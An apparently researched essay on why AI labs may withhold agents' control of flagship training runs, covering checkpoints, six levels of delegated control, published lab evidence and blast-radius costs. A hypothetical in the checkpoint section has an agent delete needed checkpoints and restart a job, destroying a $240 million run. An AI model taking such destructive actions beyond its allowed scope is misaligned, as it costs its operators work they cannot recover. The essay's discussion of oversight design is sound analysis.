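# Blast radius and AI labs' reluctance to let agents control flagship training runs

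## What it means to control a large training run

Frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, make each new leading model in one very large training run. The run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers monitor it day and night because machines break and the learning process sometimes goes wrong by itself. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a code repository to carry out tasks over many steps, now do a growing share of the labs' engineering work, but this does not mean the labs will let them control their largest runs. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an action can do before something outside the actor stops it, and on a run this large one bad action can be very expensive.

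### How a flagship run works

A flagship run is the training run for a lab's next leading model. The companies with the largest runs publish little about how they operate them, so most of the public detail comes from groups that release their models openly, infrastructure firms and a few Chinese companies.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), one of the fullest accounts, documents how the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Most of the computing went into pretraining, when the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of text in 450,000 steps. At each step, the chips split a batch of about 34 million tokens, calculate how to change the parameters to reduce the prediction error, called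 the loss, and combine their results into a single update. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks in a sandbox, a search engine or some other environment, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The K2 team trained five specialists this way, merged them into one model, and then filled the remaining gaps with worked examples. An engineer at this stage has to watch the environments and the scoring programs as well as the chips.

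The chips work in step, so one slow machine stalls the entire job, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup on a cluster of 504 chips. The same report cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours.

Checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and of the optimizer state, the running statistics that shape the next update, and a run can restart from it. The K2 team saved one about every 250 steps. On the Lablup cluster, the interval was about 2.2 hours for most of the run. The 23 abnormal terminations there each lost just under an hour of training on average, and loading the saved state took roughly another half hour. Sometimes the problem began before the latest checkpoint was saved. Engineers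 then perform a rollback, which means restarting the run from an earlier checkpoint and discarding the work done since.

Engineers take turns being on call to answer alarms at any hour, but their response times vary widely. On the Lablup cluster, the median wait before a manual restart was two minutes, but the longest was more than seven hours. Manual recoveries took a median of 3.3 hours from failure to renewed training and 53 hours in the worst case, a spread that Lablup attributes to failures at night and on weekends. An agent is attractive for this work because it could respond at any time.

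### The actions that count as control

Control of a run covers everything from looking at it to ending it.

- Reading telemetry, the stream of measurements that the run and its machines produce. The Lablup cluster yielded about 751 different metrics. Reading them changes nothing.
- Removing a machine. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe software that will remove a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because an early restart is worth more than an exact diagnosis.
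- Restarting from a checkpoint, either the latest or an older one.
- Changing a setting. The usual example is the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the parameters.
- Merging code. Engineers go on improving the training program while the run is under way. According to *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), new code enters only at permitted points, such as a checkpoint boundary or a restart after a failure, and engineers withdraw it if performance gets worse.
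- Changing the data. The K2 team switched its flagship to a new mixture of text after 210,000 steps.
- Deleting checkpoints. Storage fills up, so the K2 team clears out old checkpoints and keeps one about every 5,000 steps. Each deletion removes a place to which the run could have returned.
- Stopping the run. OpenAI did something close to this after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, when it paused frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code.

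Most of these are ordinary events. Wan and colleagues found that 17.3% of incidents over three months on ByteDance's training platform were deliberate restarts by engineers who wanted to adjust code or data. Some actions are harder to undo than others. A needless restart wastes an hour or so, but no one can restore a deleted checkpoint that had no second copy. The K2 team treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves the word "intervention" for deliberate human changes to the run's configuration, data or code.

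### One incident at six levels of control

The K2 run is a good test case. Near step 199,555 of the first phase of pretraining, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Software restarted the run from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same step. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them failed there. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. The problem returned a few hundred steps later, and the software restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times before a further rollback let it continue.

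Suppose the first jump comes at 3 a.m. and an agent is available. A lab can delegate six different amounts of the work to it.

| Level of control | What the agent does | What is left to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reports that the loss has jumped and that restarts are failing | Finding the cause, choosing a remedy and applying it |
| Diagnose | Adds that the attempts fail within a few steps of each other while every machine looks healthy, so the saved state is the likely culprit | Choosing a remedy and applying it |
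| Propose | Recommends a rollback to step 196,000 | Judging the advice and running the command |
| Act with approval | Prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer agrees | A yes or a no |
| Act within fixed limits | Rolls the run back without asking, but by no more than 5,000 steps | Setting the limit in advance and reading the report in the morning |
| Act freely | Applies whatever remedy it judges best, including a lower learning rate, skipped data or new code | Finding out afterwards |

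An agent that only proposes changes and one that acts with approval may give identical advice, but the second holds working credentials for the run, so a mistake or a misread approval can affect the run directly.

The larger change comes at the fifth level, where the agent may act without asking and so can begin to save the hours a run spends waiting for a person. At each of the first four levels, the run waits until someone wakes up, reads something and decides. A good diagnosis speeds up the decision but doesn't shorten the wait before anyone looks. The limit in the table would not have restricted the agent much on the K2 flagship run, where engineers and software rolled back pretraining 40 times, by at most 4,217 steps.

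A lab could choose different levels for different decisions. For example, it could let an agent remove machines on its own but only propose a new learning rate. Two published systems suggest how such a division might look, and both come close to acting within fixed limits. *SIGMA* (2025) describes language-model agents that search the telemetry of a live training job for the machine whose readings differ from the others. The system then isolates that machine and checks whether the job recovers. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts several settings of an experiment while it runs. The model cannot rewrite the training program, and an interface verifies each change and applies it only at permitted moments.

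Doing nothing is sometimes the right response to a loss spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push a model's test scores down to the level of guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of K2-Horizon, reports that engineers let training continue through one narrow spike and rolled back after a cluster of wide ones. Nobody can fully explain what causes spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites earlier work in which engineers replayed the same data from different checkpoints and the spikes did not return, so bad data alone cannot be the explanation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem. Engineers therefore apply remedies they cannot fully explain, so an agent should not need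 a complete theory either. It should be judged on whether it chooses a remedy that gets the run moving without harming the model.

### Agents and fixed-rule software

Much of the work of managing a large run is already automated. Every 30 minutes, the K2 team's monitor checks the last 35 minutes of loss values. If it finds ten consecutive steps in which every value exceeds 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. A looser test only notifies engineers.

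ByteDance's software goes through more steps. It removes machines that are plainly faulty. If its tests find no fault, it retries the job. If the job still fails, it rolls back recent code changes, and as a last resort it replays the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. Wan and colleagues report on 19 large jobs, each on at least 9,600 chips, in which removing machines resolved about 33% of failures, retrying 23% and rolling back code 9%.

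Fixed rules can even change how a model learns. The Chinese lab DeepSeek found that simple rollbacks did not stop loss spikes from recurring. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that, when it detects a spike, rolls the run back a short way and temporarily switches to a different method of deciding which parts of the network process each token. So labs already let software take powerful actions without a person approving each one.

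Engineers wrote this software's responses before the incident, and anyone with access to the code can list every action it might take. But an agent chooses its action during the incident, based on what it has found. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an agent's path through a task can vary from one attempt to the next. Two identical alarms might therefore lead to different repairs, neither of which a reviewer could have read in advance.

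That freedom is also the reason to want an agent. A fixed rule cannot adapt when it fails unless engineers anticipated the case. On the Lablup cluster, automatic retries once failed 30 times in a row under unchanged conditions. The K2 team deliberately left its monitor without a guard against this behaviour, because repeated failures at one step are a sign to engineers that the checkpoint needs attention. An engineer then decides how far to roll back, and an agent would take over that decision. Letting an agent act within fixed limits is a compromise between a fixed rule and an unrestricted agent, since engineers set the limits beforehand and the agent chooses within them.

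### The question

Suppose an agent has handled incidents like the 3 a.m. spike at least as well as the lab's own engineers, and often enough that nobody at the lab disputes it. What would still keep the lab from letting it act on a flagship run, and for how long?

Here, an agent "acts" when it changes the run without a person approving that particular change, either within fixed limits or freely. Its "ability" is its record of success on the kind of incident in question. Skill at handling loss spikes is no evidence of skill at merging code or choosing data, and a good record on common incidents doesn't show how the agent would behave in a rare one. If a lab withholds control because its agent often picks the wrong checkpoint, the problem is ability, and better models may fix it. The harder case is a lab that agrees the agent would probably do well but still requires an engineer's approval.

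Public information does not settle how much control agents currently have over large training runs. OpenAI states that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That reserves the largest decisions for humans, but it leaves open whether an agent at the company may roll back a training job while the on-call engineer is asleep.

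## What AI agents are allowed to do on training runs today

AI agents already do much of the technical work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies publish figures on this, mostly about how long agents work, how much code they write and how often they succeed. The figures do not cover which systems an agent can change, so outsiders must use accounts written for other purposes to infer how much control agents have. It also matters whether an account describes a small experiment, a shared cluster or a flagship run.

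### OpenAI's usage figures

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of model time a day at public prices.

The ratio measures running time, which is a poor guide to what agents achieve or control, so it doesn't show that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. If OpenAI counts time spent waiting, one agent that watched a training job around the clock would log three agent-workdays each day.

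OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, and run monitoring was among those that grew notably. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the work.

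Monitoring belongs at the first level of control, "observe", or the second, "diagnose". OpenAI doesn't divide the category by size of run, so the growth could come mostly from the many small experiments its researchers start each day. OpenAI lists integrating successful ideas into a "core training run" as a step in its research process, but gives no figure for how much of that step agents do.

The evidence that agents diagnose broken experiments is better. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic in a main internal channel for technical support also declined. Researchers evidently take these problems to agents now. An agent that finds the fault in a researcher's own experiment may well be free to repair it too, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it is.

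The figures on human intervention are hard to interpret because they don't directly measure how much authority agents have. OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and whether a person had intervened. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one intervention. A researcher might intervene because the agent has gone wrong, which is a problem of ability. Another might leave the agent alone for six hours and then read every line of its code before using any of it. That task would count as free of intervention, although the agent had no authority to put its work into use.

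When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that the model had helped debug its own training. This is evidence that an agent has helped diagnose problems in the training of a major product. It doesn't show who applied the fixes, since an agent can help with debugging by reading logs and suggesting causes.

### Anthropic's examples and its index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, counts overseeing model training as engineering, along with writing code and setting up infrastructure. Anthropic says that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. But none of the paper's examples shows Anthropic's model Claude overseeing a flagship run.

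In the closest example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

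Claude probably ran many of those tests without asking about each one, so it did more than give advice. Anthropic doesn't say who applied the fix to everyone else's jobs. There were so many jobs that most must have been small, since a single flagship run takes up much of a lab's compute. The incident is therefore evidence about the cluster as a whole.

Claude had much more freedom in a cheap research project. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

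The project used about $18,000 of compute. A $200 million flagship run would cost about 11,000 times as much. Within their experiments, the agents had reached the sixth level, "act freely", but Anthropic would hardly have noticed the loss if every experiment had failed. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so success in small experiments is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a large run.

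Agents can also influence a flagship run through its code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and some of that code is presumably in the programs that train new models, so Claude would already be influencing those runs without having access to them. As long as people review the code, Claude is in effect proposing changes. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, which implies that people still check a good deal of the code. If Anthropic dropped human review to remove the bottleneck, agents would be changing the training program without human approval, even without credentials for the run.

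Anthropic tried to measure delegation more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude even though humans supervise it, so the 26% does not measure full autonomy. Anthropic also used Claude models to rate how far Claude was in charge. Such a rating could treat a week of small experiments the same as a week of work on a flagship model, if Claude directed both to the same degree.

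### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined the same question with much better access. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings at length. METR conducted about 15 interviews and saw figures on training compute, results from unreleased models and internal documents on autonomous research contributions.

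METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but learned at Anthropic that the gains came "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions". METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The Indian Express describes human researchers as still in control of the process.

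ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". This is the most direct public statement about agents and the main stages of training, and it points to a lack of ability.

That conclusion doesn't settle what agents are allowed to do, though. An agent could restart failed jobs every night without making one of the most important contributions to training, so the conclusion is compatible with a fair amount of routine control. And if Anthropic has never allowed Claude to change a pretraining run by itself, its records would contain no autonomous contributions of that kind, and their absence alone couldn't show whether Claude was unable to make them or just not permitted to.

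Anthropic's redactions make the finding hard to check. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also denied a small number of requests for data. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the published version is not transparent about the evidence. That version also omits the detailed list of the data METR saw. A passage about which agents may change which runs could easily have been cut too.

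### What operators of large clusters have published

Companies that describe their cluster software give much more detail about how work is divided between agents and engineers. The most instructive case is Microsoft's *SIGMA*, whose design lets agents act on a live job within fixed limits. However, an appendix states that Microsoft had not yet deployed the agents online. Engineers used them offline as an aid.

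Between March and July 2025, on a cluster of up to 2,144 chips, the share of hardware failures that the platform resolved without human help rose from 43% to 98%. The average time from interruption to resumed training fell from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes. The improvement began in April, when Microsoft introduced rules-based detection and recovery, so not all of it can be credited to the agents.

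The agents helped engineers understand new faults. In one case, a memory error intermittently stalled a job on 2,048 chips. Either broken hardware or a mistake in a user's program could cause the error, and only broken hardware called for removing the machine. One agent proposed a rule for telling the two apart, another repaired the rule's code, and a third tested it on data the first had not seen. They had an accurate rule within an hour, after three rounds.

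In another job of the same size, the loss suddenly became an invalid number. The error spread so quickly that it was hard to see where it had begun. The agents narrowed the search to seven machines and then to one, and isolating that machine confirmed the diagnosis.

Having an agent write rules for handling faults lets engineers use its judgement without giving it control of the run. Engineers can test a rule on past incidents before it takes effect, and ordinary software then applies it the same way every time. However, the agent does not help with recovery when a fault first appears.

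*SIGMA* reports only one deployed language-model tool, a monitoring and diagnosis chatbot that turns operators' questions into searches of the cluster's data and explains failures. Its accuracy on 90 test questions was 87.8%, compared with 45.6% for a simpler baseline. Microsoft's platform trained a 200-billion-parameter model over 75 days, but the paper presents this run mainly as a test of the hardware and software.

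*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedMate, a system that lets a language model make one decision in an otherwise fixed procedure. SchedMate first searches a failed job's log for the earliest error, because one fault can set off thousands of later messages. The model then reads the lines around that error and decides whether the fault lies in the infrastructure, the training framework or the user's code. If it attributes the fault to the infrastructure, it also identifies the component that probably failed.

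After the model chooses a label, the software follows steps that engineers set in advance for that label. It can test the component, isolate the machine, bring in a replacement and restart the job from its last checkpoint. No one has to approve the restart, but SchedMate acts within fixed, very tight limits because the model chooses only the label.

Wang and colleagues tested SchedMate on 300 failed jobs from a cluster of 1,024 chips, and its labels were often wrong. With a small language model of 7 billion parameters, its precision was about 76%, so roughly one in four of the failures it labeled as infrastructure failures had another cause. A model more than four times as large reached only 78%. Both models are far weaker than those that frontier labs now use. Testing the component before isolating the machine should catch some of the mistakes, and a needless restart does fairly little harm.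 There is less evidence that automatic recovery helps, because Wang and colleagues tried it only in a simulator, where it reduced the average time to complete a job by about 12.5%.

The largest of these clusters relies on statistics and engineers to find components that slow down without failing outright. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring system, which Tencent has used for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 chips. In one job on 4,096 chips, slowdowns wasted about 7% of the training compute. Chips with the same role should take about the same time for the same operation, so the system compares their timings and flags outliers. Within minutes, three automatic stages narrow the search from the whole cluster to fewer than ten chips. Engineers then inspect detailed records to confirm the cause.

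ARGUS diagnoses problems with fixed algorithms, so we can infer little from it about how far Tencent trusts agents. ByteDance's recovery software and DeepSeek's response to loss spikes also follow steps that engineers wrote in advance. On this evidence, the Chinese companies automate much of the work around large runs but leave the decisions to fixed rules or people.

Zhou and colleagues also show that even the lowest level of control can be harmful. When they left a standard performance-measuring tool on throughout training, the run produced invalid numbers at the tenth step on eight chips and hung on 32 chips. Neither problem occurred without the tool. Letting an agent start new measurements is therefore riskier than letting it only read existing ones.

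### Where the accounts fall on the six levels

| Account | What the agent or software works on | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitoring of runs | Runs of unstated size | Observe, perhaps diagnose |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | The model's own training | Diagnose, perhaps higher |
| Anthropic: crashing jobs | The cluster as a whole | Diagnose, with some freedom to run tests |
| Anthropic: safety research | Small experiments | Act freely |
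| Anthropic: merged code | The company's code, probably including training programs | Propose, as long as people review the code |
| *SIGMA*: agents | Training jobs on up to 2,048 chips | Diagnose in practice, act within fixed limits by design |
| Wang and colleagues: SchedMate | Failed jobs across a cluster | Act within fixed limits, in simulation |
| Zhou and colleagues: ARGUS | A production cluster of over 10,000 chips | Diagnose, without a language-model agent |

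None of these accounts shows an agent changing a flagship run without a person's approval. The clearest case of an agent acting freely is also the cheapest work in the table. This could be because labs match an agent's freedom to the damage it could do, or because agents are better at small experiments, which are easier to score and repeat.

### How far reluctance is documented

No public account describes a lab that considers an agent good enough for the work but still insists on approving its actions. This gap could have several causes, and how plausible each one is depends on the kind of decision.

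Secrecy certainly contributes to the lack of reports of agents controlling flagship runs. Labs treat their training methods as commercial secrets, and Anthropic's redactions show how little may become public even when an outsider has seen a great deal. A lab whose agents restarted its flagship run at night would have little reason to announce it. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that agents never make such decisions, especially routine ones.

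There is firmer evidence that ability has been a limit. Anthropic chose 129 moments in which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It asked models what they would have done next, and a Claude model compared their answers with the researcher's choice. In April 2026, Anthropic's best model beat the researcher in 64% of cases, up from 51% for its best model the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

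An on-call engineer would want an agent that does well both when the human's plan is wrong and when it is sound. An agent that corrects people's mistakes but often departs from a sound plan would be valuable as an adviser but risky if given its own credentials. The models have improved since the spring, and these tests covered research sessions, so the results don't carry over directly to handling a loss spike in a training run. They do show that concern about the quality of agents' decisions could have been reason enough for a lab to keep requiring human approval this year.

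Fixed rules may also have left agents with the harder part of the job. By July 2025, the Microsoft platform was resolving about 98% of hardware failures by itself. An agent on such a cluster would mostly handle the unusual failures that remain, which offer the fewest chances to build a record of success. A lab that seems reluctant to give agents control might therefore have too few cases to judge them by.

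Some accounts show a company deliberately withholding control. The *SIGMA* team kept its agents offline and warned that language models can be inaccurate and that unvalidated output could destabilise a live system. The team was also still improving the agents, so it was holding back a tool it considered unfinished. OpenAI leaves decisions to scale, pause or deploy to people without giving a reason, and it doesn't claim that agents could make those decisions well. Its pause after the Hugging Face incident was a response to a security problem, not to the cost of an outage.

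Labs are documented to be cautious, but there is no public evidence that they would be reluctant to give control to a proven agent. Agents' inability to do the work explains the public record at least as well as reluctance does, particularly for unusual faults and decisions about how a model learns. The case for reluctance therefore has to rest on what labs stand to lose and on how people have treated capable automation elsewhere.

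### What measures of automation leave out

Better reporting could reduce the uncertainty. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors. It also wants shared standards for measuring this. Current measures include how long agents run, what share of code they write, how often they succeed, how many times humans intervene and what share of research the agents lead.

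Two labs could report the same figures for all of these and still give their agents very different powers. At both labs, agents might log 3.1 workdays per human workday, write 80% of the code and lead a quarter of the research, but one lab might let an agent roll back the flagship run overnight while the other only lets it read the run's measurements. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. Even if that happens, Anthropic could still require a human to sign off on the flagship run.

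The Epoch taxonomy comes closer, because one of its six phases, "running", includes training runs. But OpenAI measures each kind of work by the amount of text that agents process. A rollback can take one short command, while a report on a harmless fluctuation may fill several pages, so this measure gives very little weight to the actions with the largest consequences.

The *SIGMA* team set a better example by publishing the monthly share of failures resolved without a person. This measure counts actual incidents and records whether the system had to wait for someone. A frontier lab could publish a similar count for its flagship run, with separate totals for changes made by fixed rules, by agents and by engineers, and the number of agents' changes that a person approved first. The K2 team already publishes much of its record of rollbacks, restarts and deliberate changes. Such totals would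 give competitors little help in training a better model.

Counts of past actions would still miss permissions that an agent holds but has never used. To find those, someone would have to inspect the agent's credentials. METR has some experience near these systems. One of its staff members spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents in March 2026, and another took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI that METR reported in October. Anthropic has promised to host embedded outside evaluators, who could compare what agents have done on the flagship run with what their credentials would have let them do.

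## How much one bad action can cost a run

An agent's unused permissions matter because a single mistake with them could do a lot of damage. The damage depends largely on which tool carries out the action and how soon somebody notices the mistake.

### Blast radius, probability and expected loss

Engineers define blast radius differently. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post about data-centre design, calls it "the extent of an incident's impact". Kang (2025), in slides for Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as the maximum impact a failure might have. The maximum is more useful to a lab deciding what an agent may do, because the lab has to decide before it knows what will go wrong.

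The blog post's example is backup power. AWS used to rely on battery systems so large that they needed their own room, and a fault in one could affect a great many machines. It now puts a small unit in every rack, so a unit's failure should affect only that rack.

Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, distinguishes two ways to limit the damage from a failure. Isolating parts of a system from each other limits how far the failure spreads, and fast recovery limits how long it lasts.

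The expected loss from an action is the probability that it goes wrong multiplied by its blast radius, which is the loss if it does. Suppose one in ten of an agent's restarts is a mistake that costs $250,000. The expected loss is $25,000 per restart. If one in 10,000 of its storage clean-ups destroys $240 million of work, the expected loss is almost the same, at $24,000 per clean-up. But a lab could lose its next model to a single bad clean-up, whereas it can absorb a bad restart every week.

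A more careful agent makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake can still do as much damage. A lab can limit that damage without improving the agent, as Amazon did for mistakes by its human engineers after an outage in 2017.

### The 2017 Amazon outage

On the morning of February 28, 2017, an authorized AWS engineer was following an established procedure to investigate a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) explains that one step was a command to remove a few servers. The engineer entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed many more than intended.

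The extra servers supported two other parts of S3, the index of where every object was stored and the system that allocated space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not performed in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was not fully back until 1:54 p.m.

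Other AWS services in the region depended on S3 and failed with it. Outside products that relied on S3, such as the workplace tools Slack and Trello, also failed (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). AWS couldn't update its public status page for the first two hours because the software for editing it also relied on S3.

AWS concluded that the main problem was the tool, which had let an engineer's ordinary typing error remove too much capacity too quickly. It slowed the tool down and added a check that stops it from taking any part of the service below its minimum capacity, so the same error would do far less damage today.

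An agent's blast radius depends on what its commands can do, so two labs could use the same agent and face very different losses.

AWS also limits damage by dividing services into "cells". Its *Why use a cell-based architecture?* describes each cell as a complete, independent copy of a service with a fixed maximum size, so that a failure in one should leave the others working. Containing failures is difficult even for AWS. In October 2025, a failure in one internal system spread to two others and caused a 15-hour outage that affected thousands of sites, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

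A training run is even harder to divide, because all its chips contribute to a single set of parameters. Each machine contributes a gradient to the next update, and Wan and colleagues warn that one machine's corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for the entire model. Engineers can't confine that damage to part of the run, so they have to limit it by going back to a checkpoint from before it happened.

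### What an hour of a flagship run costs

A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

**Loss = accelerators × hourly price × (hours of work discarded + hours to restart) + cost of delay**

Accelerators are the training chips. The discarded work is the computation they did between the last usable checkpoint and the failure. The hours to restart include diagnosis, waiting for a person and loading the saved state, because the chips cost money throughout.

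A run on 100,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each would cost $250,000 an hour. The table compares it with a run on 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used for Llama 3. The figures leave out the cost of delay and, except for the crash, the time to restart.

| Case | Hours lost | Loss on 100,000 chips | Loss on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash that costs one hour in all | 1 | $250,000 | $41,000 |
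| A silent fault found after three days | 72 | $18 million | $2.9 million |
| Deletion of every checkpoint on day 40 | 960 | $240 million | $39 million |

The price is the weaker of the two assumptions. It is a round figure for renting one chip rather than a quoted price, and a lab that owns its chips pays for hardware, electricity and buildings instead. Every loss in the table is proportional to the price, so the losses would double at $5 and halve at $1.25.

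The evidence for the scale is stronger. Wan and colleagues noted in 2025 that xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 chips, although a cluster's size doesn't show how many of its chips work on one run. Whether a run is worth "hundreds of millions" also depends on its scale. At $2.50 per chip-hour, Meta's entire 54-day run would have cost at most about $53 million.

An hour is a slightly low estimate for a crash. On the Lablup cluster, the average lost work and average loading time added up to about an hour and a half, or roughly $380,000 at the larger scale. The lab can lose less work by saving more often, but saving also takes time. The standard way to balance the two is the Young/Daly model, which *From Detection to Recovery* applies to its own data.

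Let δ be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so failures waste a fraction T/2M. The sum of the two is smallest when

**T = √(2δM)**

For most of the Lablup run, δ was about 18 seconds and M about 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The actual interval was about three times as long. Saving and lost work together used up 2.2% of the run, when the best interval would have used up about 1.3%.

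Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. With such a system, an ordinary crash discards almost no work, and nearly all of the loss is the time it takes to restart.

### Whether one action can destroy a run

By this formula, most bad actions cannot destroy a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If an agent sets the learning rate too high and an engineer notices within two hours, the lab goes back to an earlier checkpoint and loses perhaps $750,000, including the cost of an hour to restart.

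Even a badly judged rollback does limited damage. If a $240 million run lasted as long as the K2 flagship's pretraining, an unnecessary rollback as long as the largest one in the K2 run would waste about $2.2 million. If the later checkpoints still exist, the lab can return to them and lose only the time it took to notice the mistake.

Deleting the checkpoints themselves is the exception, and it is a plausible mistake. Each checkpoint on the Lablup cluster took up about 1.3 terabytes, and storage use there more than doubled in 55 days, so an agent could easily be given the job of clearing out old checkpoints. A clean-up command with a wrong input would resemble the one at AWS.

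However, deletion alone would not destroy a run that was still going. The current model is in the chips' memory, and the job writes a new checkpoint at the next scheduled save. The lab would lose all forty days only if the job also stopped before that save. At the Lablup cluster's failure rate and usual interval between saves, the chance of an accidental crash in that time would be at most about 4%.

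The danger is greater if the agent itself stops the job. For example, it might find that a run has stalled because the disk is full, delete what it takes to be old files and then restart the job. If the run needed those files to resume, these two ordinary steps would cause the $240 million loss.

ByteDance spreads checkpoint backups across groups of machines so that no single hardware failure can destroy both a checkpoint and its backup. This does not protect against an actor whose credentials give access to every copy. The $240 million case therefore requires an agent with unusually broad permissions, and a lab can rule it out by keeping some copies where the agent cannot access them.

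Checkpoints also can't protect a run from damage that began before the oldest useful one. The K2 team limits this problem by keeping one old checkpoint about every 5,000 steps. An engineer who discovered an old fault could return to the last retained checkpoint before it began and repeat up to 5,000 steps from before the fault. On a $240 million run of K2's length, repeating those steps would cost up to about $2.7 million. The larger loss is the training done since the fault began, which depends on how long the fault went unnoticed.

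### Silent faults

A silent fault is an error that harms the model or wastes compute without stopping the run. In a run on 100,000 chips, each day the fault goes unnoticed adds $6 million to the loss if the lab has to discard the work.

In a recorded talk about training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025, OpenAI staff described a rare and confusing fault. Several problems were open at once, and their symptoms seemed unrelated. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the talk with quotations. The cause was a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library.

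OpenAI used custom code for most of the heavy calculation and relied on PyTorch's functions only in unusual cases. An engineer found the bug while reading code that most other users of the library would never trigger, and one fix made all the symptoms disappear.

The accounts differ on how silent the bug was. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a write-up by Weights & Biases, which sells experiment-tracking software, mentions "silent correctness failures". But *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the talk, quotes an engineer who describes a crash once every hundred or thousand steps that was "very easy to dismiss". A crash is visible, so the team could apparently see the symptom but not the cause. Neither account gives the bug's duration or cost, so neither can confirm the $18 million estimate.

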